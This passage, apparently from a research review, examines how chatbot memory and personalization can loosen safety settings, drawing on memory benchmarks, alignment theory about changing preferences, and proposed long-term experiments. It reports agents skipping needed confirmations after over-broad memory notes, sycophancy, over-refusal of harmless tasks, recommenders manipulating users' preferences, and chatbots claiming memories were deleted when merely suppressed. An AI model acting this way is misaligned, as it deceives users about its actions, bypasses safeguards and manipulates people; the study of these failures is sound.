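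Their remedy keeps the memories but adds a check before the model answers. A language model identifies any retrieved memories that might make the request seem acceptable, then writes a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften the response to a dangerous request. With GPT-4o-mini, the check reduced the harmful-answer rate from 28.7 to 19.6 percent for MemOS, from 28.5 to 19.4 percent for MemU, and from 29.7 to 24.1 percent for A-Mem.

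Two of those rates are below the 23.1 percent the model scored without memory, so the reminder probably makes the model more cautious in general as well as counteracting the memories. With the reminder, the model recalled facts about the user about as well as before when using MemOS and MemU, but clearly less well when using A-Mem.

### Newer models, and memory that tightens

The PS-Bench models are old by now, and personal information doesn't always make newer ones more permissive. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents based on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a short biography and a disclosure about the user's mental health tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks, although several models also refused harmless tasks more often. These results suggest that the direction of the effect depends on what the chatbot has stored. They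 don't contradict PS-Bench, because a mental health disclosure is a much clearer warning sign than a love of hiking.

Companies can also design memory to make a chatbot more careful. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, separately from the memory it uses for personalization. In its tests of difficult cases that spanned several conversations, the changes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. Testers had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries.

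### Memories in the wrong place

A preference that is reasonable in one part of someone's life could make a chatbot's answers more permissive in another. A horror writer might want gore in her drafts, for example, but not in a bedtime story for her son. Pulipaka and colleagues call the general problem cross-domain leakage. Their benchmark also tests for memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively.

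Across the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the median failure rate was 53 percent for leakage and 97.8 percent for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4 percent for leakage and 59 percent for sycophancy.

These figures greatly overstate how often such failures would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers ran an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. They also used a control that PS-Bench lacks, randomly swapping memories between test cases. This reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, so much of the problem came from the particular memories rather than from just having extra text.

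It is hard to remove irrelevant memories without also losing helpful ones. One filter admitted only memories that were similar enough to the question. At its strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 percent. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) divided the memories into sections without removing any, which reduced leakage on the same benchmark by an average of 8 percent.

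### When one request becomes a rule

Memory can also turn a one-off request into a standing preference. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had simulated users tell coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during trivial chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about these requests, and the researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted without a necessary check in 66 to 81 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent without memory.

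The notes were part of the problem. Of 599 notes, 93 percent were broader than the user's original instructions. Giving the agent the full transcript instead of a note usually led to fewer unsafe actions. If notes about sensitive content are also too broad, a man who asks for one gory story at Halloween could end up with a note saying that he likes gore.

Liang and colleagues didn't test sensitive content, though, and their other experiments show that notes can make a model either more lenient or more critical. After users asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred a user's poem over a better one 55 percent of the time, up from 21 percent. After users complained about uncritical feedback, the newer Claude Fable 5 found nonexistent flaws in 54 percent of sound arguments, compared with at most 4 percent without memory. A user who once asked for milder stories might therefore keep getting them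 for months.

The problem is more one-sided if the memory system stores what the user said but not the chatbot's objections. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then tested whether the model would abandon an answer it had previously got right and adopt the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7 percent of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and between 18.1 and 41.2 percent of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science and medicine, the rates were 1.1 percent with the conversation and up to 3.7 percent with memory.

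Bensal and colleagues trace much of the increase to extraction, which preserved the user's misconception but discarded the context that corrected it. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). The rates were lower with another system, Zep, at 24.8 percent after support and 15.7 percent after criticism.

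This gives some support to the earlier conjecture that memory could collect evidence only for loosening a setting, since a system like Mem0 might record a request for extreme violence but not the chatbot's refusal. However, the experiment tested users' beliefs rather than the kinds of content they wanted. Memory also helped when the user was right about a moral question and the model had been wrong, leading the model to the correct answer 72 to 87 percent of the time.

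### When an agent stores its own agreement

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents decide what to save. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a questionable claim in a first chat. The agent was asked three neutral questions in a second chat, with only its own notes carried over from the first. They tested sixteen models on two agent platforms, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

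Answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent when it had not. The agents weren't randomly assigned to save claims, so they may have saved the ones they would have accepted anyway. But among runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points. In 38.8 percent of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by recording a passing opinion as an established preference.

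Newer models failed much less often overall. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 percent for GPT-5.5 to 15.2 percent for GPT-6 Sol. Better judgment within a conversation has reduced the number of bad notes, but those notes are still harmful. Across the newest generation of models, the failure rate was 40.8 percent when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8 percent when it had not.

### How easily memories can be undone

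A loosened setting is a ratchet only if it is harder to tighten than to loosen. The evidence on memory suggests that correcting a mistake is much easier before the system has saved it to memory. In Bensal and colleagues' simulations, having users admit their error during the original conversation reduced sycophancy with Mem0 on moral questions from 42.1 to 6.9 percent.

Mao and colleagues tested corrections made after the agent had a chance to save the claim. With the model MiniMax-M3 on Hermes-Agent, having the user take the claim back reduced later failures on the same subject only from 36.3 to 33.6 percent. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note worked better, reducing them to 30.3 percent. The agent had saved the claim in less than a quarter of runs, so even a perfect correction could not have lowered the overall rate by much.

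People also change their preferences without retracting anything, and memory systems often miss the change. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, users replaced an old preference with a new one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 22 to 49 percent of its answers, depending on which of seven memory systems it used, compared with 16 percent when it could read the full conversations.

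A chatbot can retrieve a user's new preference and still fail to follow it. A-Mem retrieved both the old and new preferences in almost 99 percent of cases, but the smaller Qwen3-8B answered correctly in only 24 percent of them. A new father who asks for less violence might therefore keep getting stories as violent as before, even though the chatbot has a record of his request. The same failure would also delay a user who wants a looser setting, so it would favor permissiveness only if permissive preferences were more likely to enter the memory.

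### One loosening or many?

PS-Bench compares a chatbot with memories to one without them, so it shows a one-time loosening. Guo and colleagues suggest that the effect could build on itself. If the system stores an exchange in which the model gave a permissive answer, retrieving it later could make another permissive answer more likely. They didn't test this loop, and the answer to one harmful request in their tests did not affect the answers to others.

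Even without such a loop, a one-time loosening on each subject could look like a gradual climb. Suppose that one conversation in fifty produces a memory that makes some harmful request seem acceptable. The chance that the user's history contains at least one such memory after *n* conversations is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 18 percent after 10 conversations, 64 percent after 50 and 95 percent after 150. Harmful answers would become more common over several months, then level off once the system could fill its three slots with suitable memories. The setting would have become more permissive, up to a limit, and would tend to stay there unless something removed the old memories.

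Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, provide better evidence of continued movement. They simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university, and used real emails from the energy company Enron. Every 200 interactions, they froze the assistant's memory, tested it with the same 40 requests, and compared its answers with those of an assistant without memory. Because the requests stayed the same, any trend had to come from the growing memory.

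In the simulated offices, systems that searched widely through their history reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 percent, compared with about 10 to 20 percent for a system that favored recent interactions. The researchers had chosen requests likely to cause trouble, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend also mostly persisted when the researchers changed the order of the past interactions, so the accumulated content mattered more than any step-by-step escalation.

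The violations were mostly mistakes such as giving one patient's information to another, which is different from producing more extreme content. A second experiment is a little more relevant to weakened safeguards. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents increasing amounts of routine, unrelated notes and tested whether they would expose passwords and other credentials. Violations rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. The researchers think longer memories dilute the model's attention to safety instructions, which could happen even when no memory is related to the request.

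Agents that learn from records of their own work can also become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45 percent after it accumulated experience, and its harmful-answer rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In another experiment in the paper, safety stayed stable for dozens of rounds before collapsing at round 60, which a shorter test would have missed. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined persistently over as many as 800 steps, even when the agents learned only from harmless tasks. Storing examples of refusals helped, but made the agents refuse too often. However, these agents were reusing methods that had worked before, not remembering a particular person's preferences.

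Repeated summarizing could also strengthen a stored preference. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how "sometimes enjoys horror" might eventually become "loves horror" as a system repeatedly compresses its memory. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

Researchers could test whether memory creates a permissiveness ratchet by adapting Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method and following individual users for several months. Each week, they would save a copy of the chatbot's memory of each user, test the chatbot with that memory on the same requests, ranked from mild to extreme, and record the most extreme request it answered. Testing the chatbot without memory would reveal changes caused by model updates. Repeating the test with equally long memories from other people would separate the effect of knowing this user from the effect of extra text.

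The researchers would also need to compare a chatbot that stores its own answers to sensitive requests with one that doesn't, to see whether permissive answers lead to more permissive answers. They would then need to test whether the setting tightens again when users make only mild requests for as long as the first phase lasted. If twelve weeks of ordinary use loosened the setting by two levels and twelve weeks of mild requests tightened it by only half a level, the chatbot would have a ratchet.

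## Which preferences should a safety setting obey?

If a chatbot loosens its safeguards because it misread a user's hobbies, the user can object that she never wanted this. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when a user has come to want more extreme material and is happy with the change. Suppose a man who used to find videos of street fights unpleasant has spent a year on a video app and now looks forward to the bloodiest ones. His earlier self would be dismayed, but he now thinks he used to be squeamish. Better data could show what changed his taste, but it couldn't settle whether the change was bad.

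*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. The dispute is about what makes a change permissible, since everyone's preferences change and that alone can't be objectionable.

### A model in which wishes can change

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. The system observes a situation *s*, takes an action *a*, and gets a reward from a fixed scoring rule, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s*′ is the situation that follows. The goal is to maximize total reward over some number of steps. This works for a board game, where the scoring rules stay the same whatever the players do.

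*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to people whose wishes change. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person has a state of mind θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state of mind has its own reward function, *R*θ. An action can change the situation, the state of mind, or both. The model can therefore represent how a person now judges something that would happen after they had changed.

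In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him keep or return to his original views. The original Bob rates each exposure at −100, and the changed Bob rates it at +100. In a mathematically identical example in the appendix, doing nothing is worth +10 to the original self and −100 to the changed one. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, these values give the following totals over three steps.

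| Step | Always influence Bob | Always do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | −100 | +10 |
| 2 | +100 | +10 |
| 3 | +100 | +10 |
| Total | +100 | +30 |

Over two steps, influencing Bob would score 0 in total and doing nothing would score 20, so the system would leave him alone. Over three or more steps, it would score higher by changing him. But if the original Bob rated all of the first three steps, influence would total −300 and doing nothing +30. If the changed Bob rated them all, influence would total +300 and doing nothing −300. Each version of Bob clearly prefers a different policy, so no policy is best for both.

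The original Bob couldn't settle the matter by giving a rating worse than −100 to show that he really minded. If he rated exposure at −1,000, influence would have the higher total from the thirteenth step, which a daily user would reach in under two weeks. He could choose a still lower number, but the changed Bob could then raise his own, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest never ends. Adding up the ratings also assumes that a point means the same thing to both men, which philosophers dispute.

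Scoring by present wishes can even go against what every version of a person wants. In another of the paper's examples, the original self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. But over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains because the changed self rates both options higher.

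The ratings alone can't determine which self deserves more weight. Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does so anyway, then once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Many people would side with the original Bob and the changed Diana. A rule based only on the ratings must treat the two cases alike, so a company needs some further reason to treat a new taste for gore like Bob's conspiracies or like Diana's exercise.

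### Following the user or freezing the first choice

A setting that always follows the user's present wishes applies the standard in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward objective. A system that looks only one step ahead would not change the original Bob's views. But if a friend converted him to conspiracy theories, the system would then supply them at every step, and in this model Bob returns to his old views only when the supply stops. A setting that follows present wishes can therefore make a change hard to reverse even if it didn't start the change.

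Freezing the setting at the user's first choice matches the initial reward objective, which scores every later step by the person's original wishes. This protects Bob's original preferences, but it also blocks changes that people would welcome. A woman who chose the strictest level at 18 may want frank medical and sexual information at 30, and it would be odd to hold her to the earlier choice.

Freezing a user's preferences can also be risky. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wishes, the same objective will keep him one. If he recovers, the best policy under that objective is to convert him again, because the objective ignores what he wants after recovering. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will probably repeat the same wishes if the system has kept him in the same state of mind. A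 frozen safety setting could cause a similar problem for a user who picks a very permissive level during a bad month.

Ordinary personalization doesn't resolve the conflict. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes it for targeting the preferences the system currently infers without accounting for how the user changes.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to whose wishes should count. The table applies each answer to Bob and to Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate life as a poet.

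| Notion | How it judges each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's wishes at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | By the wishes the person ends up with | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | By the wishes at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | By the wishes the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
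| Constrained real-time reward | By present wishes, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | By present wishes, one step ahead | Leaves him alone until something else converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | By one set of wishes that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
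| ParetoUD | Every possible self must find the result at least as good as having no system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to manipulate people. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, because only the preferences he ends up with count. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

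Derek's case shows why protecting someone's original wishes doesn't prevent unwanted influence. The best way to satisfy his ambition is to make him a poet, but living as one changes what he wants, and he then rates each further step at −10. Natural shifts reward, which is related to the "safe shifts" in Carroll's earlier work on recommender systems, has the same problem. It uses the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant, and he would have kept his ambition.

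Looking only one step ahead also favors clickbait, which people click on now and resent later. And retraining can undo this short horizon, much as the outer loops did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under idealized conditions, repeatedly retraining a recommender to predict watch time for a whole session will make it behave like a system that plans far ahead.

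The two notions that leave both men alone are very cautious. Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence, so it would forbid a chatbot from helping someone lose a taste they hated. ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, allows influence that every self approves of. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But a man's squeamish self and his gore-loving self are unlikely to agree on any change to his setting. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that in real situations ParetoUD would probably often recommend doing nothing.

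Both cautious notions also require a definition of doing nothing. For a video app, doing nothing could mean a chronological feed, the default safety setting or no app at all. The same loosening could count as influence under one definition but not another.

These examples use invented numbers, so they show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

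### Wishes about one's own wishes

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender can't tell welcome changes in a user's preferences from unwelcome ones unless it knows the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad to enjoy it has what the paper calls a righteous pleasure. If two men have identical records of watching gory clips to the end, a setting inferred from those records would treat them the same, even if only one wants help stopping.

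People also have wishes about how their tastes develop. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so a recommender that gradually changed his taste would be helping him. People may also care about what causes the change, and welcome it when it comes from their own efforts but resent it when a company causes it. Some users have such views about AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a survey in which 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions.

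The dynamic-reward model can't directly represent these wishes because its ratings apply to actions and situations, not to changes from one set of wishes to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding these wishes to the model.

Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are harder to change than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a recommender could change them too, and then change the ordinary preferences with the user's apparent approval. The man who once wished he didn't enjoy gore might stop minding that he does. Nobody knows how easily a system could cause this. Nor does a meta-preference always deserve more respect than the preference it conflicts with. A gay man who grew up being told to be ashamed of his desires may wish he didn't enjoy erotica, and a setting that enforced this wish would impose the judgment of the people who shamed him.

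### Consent before the change

Ashton and Franklin also propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change the user's preferences and ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it infers that someone loves 1970s musicals and they disagree, it can treat the evidence as an anomaly.

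This would catch many mistaken inferences, but consent to a change in taste requires much more information than a film rating, which describes the film but not its effect on the viewer. In the simulated test of safe shifts, the model that forecast users' preferences greatly underestimated the harm from the worst recommender, so a warning based on such a forecast could falsely reassure users.

An even more serious difficulty is that a ratchet moves in steps. Suppose a man at level 3 agrees to try level 4, then agrees to go up another level each month. By the time he agrees to level 8, four months of stronger content may have shaped his answer. He consented to every step, but he might have refused level 8 if asked at level 3.

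The app could instead ask him at the start to choose a level it should never exceed. Alice, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, illustrates the problem with this. She tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, her first instruction binds her permanently, but if it complies, that instruction had no effect. A reasonable compromise for a safety setting would be to make a higher limit take effect only after a week, so that he could still raise it after a lasting change of mind but not on a passing urge.

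### Endorsement on reflection

Another approach is to ask people afterward whether they approve of how they have changed. Kanwal and Tran include this among several limits on how an AI system may influence someone. Their measure of "reflective endorsement" is low when a person regrets what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end. It would be low for a user who feels an app has spoiled his evenings, even if he kept watching every night.

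A test that relies on a person's final preferences would not detect Bob's conversion, because the changed Bob is delighted. It has the same weakness as final reward, since the system may have produced the approval being measured. A tougher test would involve telling the user exactly how his feed had changed, giving him a few weeks without it, and then asking whether he approves of the change. He would be asked more than once, because people's answers to moral questions can vary over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticizes alignment methods for relying on static snapshots that miss these changes.

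Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone. They also want to limit conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, which they call inner coherence. At each time *t*, *D*ₜ measures how strongly these layers disagree about what to do. The total over time must stay within a tolerance ε:

Σ γᵗ *D*ₜ ≤ ε

Here γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives less weight to conflict further in the future. The constraint would restrict an app that kept tempting a man with violent clips he was trying to give up. However, the conflict would also disappear if he lost his scruples and kept watching. Kanwal and Tran would prefer the immediate want to change to fit the deeper commitment, but some of the measures of disagreement they suggest are symmetric, so the result is the same whichever one changes.

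Their further limit on how much a system may change a person at all would help here. But someone still has to choose its size, and it would restrict welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones.

### No hidden steering

People may object less to a new taste than to finding out that somebody secretly cultivated it. Under a test based on openness, a change would be acceptable if the user could see what the system was doing and why. This test is practical because an auditor can apply it without deciding which of a person's selves is the real one.

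Openness isn't enough, though. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who think people can be manipulated even when they know it's happening and understand how it works. The lopsided video app could state its rule in its settings menu and still push users toward more violent clips than they like.

It also matters whether the test covers only deliberate steering. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was finalized, argued that the draft's focus on behavior could let systems change people's preferences without breaking the rules, as long as the effect on behavior came much later. It proposed banning systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences. That wording would cover a company that set out to give users a taste for gore, but probably not a recommender that did so as a side effect of predicting clicks. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects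 as influence, because the person changes just as much either way.

### The case against second-guessing users

Under all these tests, a new taste may need some kind of approval, an idea that people who object to paternalism reject. Nobody asks a man who has come to love horror novels whether his younger self would have agreed, or whether his friends influenced him unfairly. Books, marriages and jobs change what people want without anyone's informed consent. If a competent adult enjoys what he watches and harms nobody, it seems presumptuous for a company to tell him that his taste isn't really his own. The company would also have to decide which version of him to follow, and it might well choose the one that is easiest to defend in public.

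This is a strong argument against tightening a contented user's setting without asking him, but a much weaker defense of the process that loosened it. An app that gains from changing its users also interferes with their choices, so someone who wants adults left alone has as much reason to object to that as to a company that overrules them. Friends also influence each other's tastes, but they don't test thousands of variations to see which one keeps a person watching.

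A company could therefore respect a man's current taste and still remove whatever pushed him toward it. It could stop inferring looser settings, tell him how his level had changed, and let him choose his own level, even if he stayed at 8. Similarly, one respondent in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* wrote that AI shouldn't use aggressive or abusive language "unless expressly requested".

The argument is weaker for people whose judgment is impaired or still developing. A 14-year-old may be content with violent pornography, and a man in a suicidal crisis may want detailed information about methods. A company has reason to protect these users from harm even though they would object.

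### Harm to other people

A user's consent can excuse some harm to himself, but he can't consent on behalf of anyone else. If he asks an image generator for sexual pictures of a colleague, it doesn't matter how long he has wanted them or whether he would endorse that preference after years of reflection, because the colleague hasn't agreed. The same applies to requests for help with stalking someone or building a weapon. No personalized setting should allow these requests.

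Content on the same subject can pose different kinds of harm. A graphic story about an invented murder mainly affects the user who reads it, but the same story about a real neighbor could be a threat if the user sends it to her. A roast is harmless fun when the user asks to be its target, but it may be harassment if the target is a classmate. A setting that records only how much violence or abuse a user tolerates wouldn't capture this difference, so the system also has to account for who else the request involves.

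A man's growing appetite for extreme clips may also affect others less directly, by influencing the rankings they see or how he treats his partner. The evidence on violent and sexual material is too mixed to assume such harm in any particular case. It would be unfair to restrict every contented user because harm is possible, but a company can't dismiss that possibility just because its users are happy.

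## What monitoring of personal safety settings would need

A company that has decided which preferences to respect still has to find out whether its safety settings are drifting. None of the experiments described so far followed real users' settings long enough to tell. Researchers have already tried most of the necessary methods in recommender experiments, chatbot trials and tests of memory systems, but a study would have to combine them and run for months instead of weeks.

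### Measurements to take

Monitoring needs a fixed scale for how extreme content is, and people or software must apply it the same way throughout. On a scale of violence, for example, level 2 might be a punch with no blood and level 8 a close view of a fatal wound. A company could hide the same 100 reference clips in every month's batch for rating. If their average score fell from 5.0 to 4.4 over a year, the raters would have become harder to shock, and the company could correct its other scores. If software does the rating, the company should keep the original version running alongside any new one. Platforms already score content with classifiers, as Facebook did with borderline nudity, so this would take fairly little extra work.

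The company also needs separate, dated records of the setting, the system's estimate of what the user wants, and the content delivered. It should record the cause of each change in the setting, which might be the user, an inference, a new model or a new policy. Platforms already hold much of this information. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives examples of platform data that researchers can request, including individual histories of exposure and engagement, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users. The examples don't include a record of why one person's setting changed, so recording the cause is a proposal.

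Monitoring would need to include asking people what they want, because logs can't show this. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that language model researchers should measure how users change over long periods instead of judging only single conversations. In its example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious, but a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be at growing risk. The amount of text is similar, so a system that ignores dates could miss the difference.

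Psychologists have tested questionnaires for many of the outcomes that interest Mitchell and colleagues, such as loneliness and dependence. Software can also estimate these outcomes from what people write, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that unvalidated estimates are weak and that a person who never mentions a symptom may still have it. For safety settings, a company could show users the same ranked descriptions of content every three months and ask for the highest level they want to see. It could also ask whether they were glad to have seen the content they received and whether they wish their tastes were different.

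Mitchell and colleagues want developers to feed long-term measurements back into training. This could help, but a chatbot trained to improve people's survey answers might learn to influence the answers without making anyone better off. Developers would then need another measure that they never used in training.

Finally, the company should run the memory test proposed earlier, sending the same ranked requests to accounts with months of history. Bogen argues that safety tests usually examine a model on its own, although some risks come from combining it with information it has gathered about a person. A chatbot could pass every pre-release test with an empty memory and still behave differently for someone who has used it for a year.

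### Switching adaptation on and off

If these measurements rose, adaptation might not be the cause, since people's tastes change anyway and companies update their models. Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to study long-term effects. Controlled trials can identify causes, but participants drop out, or behave differently because they know researchers are watching. The chatbot trials described in the paper lasted only three to twelve weeks. Records of ordinary use capture more natural behavior but can't separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life. Researchers can safely expose simulated users to harmful experiences, but the simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods.

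A company can run a randomized experiment under ordinary use inside its own product. It could ask new users to choose a starting level, then randomly assign those who consent to one of three groups. The first, a holdout group, would keep its starting level for six months, although anyone in it could still tighten theirs. Users in the second group would choose their own setting and get a monthly reminder that they can change it. In the third group, the system would infer each user's setting.

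The group with chosen settings is necessary because people in the holdout group can't get stronger content even if they want it. If the company compared only the holdout and adaptive groups, the adaptive group would get more extreme content even if the system was only adjusting to tastes people already had. The chosen settings show how far people go when they decide for themselves, while surveys of the holdout group show how people's wishes change when the setting doesn't loosen.

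The company should also run a separate test, switching adaptation off for a random half of existing users. This test alone could miss a lasting effect. Suppose that after six months without adaptation, 20 percent of people want content at least two levels stronger than they did at the start, and that adaptation permanently raises this to 25 percent. Switching it off would leave the figure at 25 percent, so the company would find no difference between the two halves and might conclude that adaptation does nothing. Similarly, attitudes in the X experiment moved when the algorithm was switched on but hardly moved back when it was switched off.

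The test on new users would detect that rise but wouldn't show whether it reverses. After the six months, the company could switch adaptation off for half of the adaptive group, clear their stored profiles, and return them to their starting level. If these users soon loosened the setting by hand more often than people who had chosen their own settings all along, their preferences had probably shifted, not just the system's estimate of them.

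### How many people it takes

To compare a share *p*₁ in one group with a share *p*₂ in another, researchers need about this many people in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, meaning a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

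If 20 percent of the holdout group come to want content at least two levels stronger, detecting a rate of 25 percent in the other group takes about 1,100 people per group. Detecting a rate of 21 percent, a difference one-fifth as large, takes about 25,600 per group, more than 20 times as many.

A small study that finds no difference is also less informative than a large one that finds none. If two groups of 1,100 people had identical results, the true difference could still be as large as about 3.3 percentage points in either direction, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 25,600 people per group, the margin is about 0.7 points. Only the larger study could come close to ruling out a ratchet, and it could still miss one that affects very few people.

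Suppose adaptation affects only 2 percent of users but raises their rate from 20 to 60 percent. The overall rate would rise to 20.8 percent, and the company would need about 40,000 people per group to detect the increase. If it could identify the susceptible users beforehand, it would need fewer than 30 per group. It would have to decide how to identify them before seeing the results, because anyone who searches enough subgroups will find one that seems to have drifted.

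Some people will also drop out. If 30 percent do, the company has to recruit about 1,600 people per group to end up with 1,100. Worse, if squeamish people leave the adaptive group, those who remain will look more tolerant. The company should try to survey the people who left and count them in the group they started in.

### Deciding in advance what would count

Each of the three views can explain almost any result after the fact, so the company should publish its predictions before collecting data. It might treat a difference of less than one percentage point as too small to matter. The table gives one possible set of predictions.

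| View | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings should follow the user | The adaptive group reports fewer needless refusals and no more unwanted content than the group with chosen settings | The adaptive group gets more content it didn't want, or regrets the change after a break |
| Settings that follow the user will drift | The adaptive group's settings loosen further than chosen ones and take longer to tighten than they took to loosen | Inferred and chosen settings end up at about the same level, or inferred ones tighten as easily as they loosened |
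| Users seek extreme content, and systems mostly don't push them | People who wanted strong content at the start account for nearly all of the increase, and chosen settings loosen just as far | Stronger content also spreads among people in the adaptive group who had shown no interest in it |

More than one view could turn out to be right, since an inferred setting might suit most people and drift for a few. The experiment couldn't settle the claim that adults are entitled to choose what they see, because that claim doesn't depend on the choice being good for them.

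### Responses and their costs

If the experiment found a ratchet, one response would be to make loosened settings expire. For example, a change from level 3 to level 6 might lapse after 90 days unless the user renewed it. This would keep a choice made during a bad month from determining what he sees for years, but it would annoy people whose tastes are settled, and many users would probably click "renew" without thinking. Tightened settings shouldn't expire, because someone who turned off betting videos to stop gambling is unlikely to want them back after 90 days.

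Tightening should also take no more effort than loosening. If a single tap after a refusal can loosen a setting, a single tap after an upsetting answer should be able to tighten it. On TikTok, rejecting a topic takes more effort than watching it. Even with equal effort, the evidence would be skewed if people complain about refusals more readily than about answers they regret. The company could correct for this by asking people about a random sample of refusals and answers, though this would interrupt them.

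A visible history would list the date and cause of each change, with a button to undo it. That would help a new father who tightened his settings but still gets violent stories. But anyone who picked up his phone could read a list of his requests, so the history should probably require a password.

Undo controls also have to work. When Bogen's team tested several chatbots' memory controls, the replies sometimes indicated that a memory had been removed, but further questioning revealed that it was only being suppressed. Users may have to delete both the memory and the conversation it came from. A reader tried to reproduce the false deletion with ChatGPT and couldn't, so it is unclear how common the problem is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* recommends testing whether deletion features actually work, limiting how long companies keep personal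 data, and setting stricter defaults for sensitive subjects.

### Telling a change of mind from a corrupted memory

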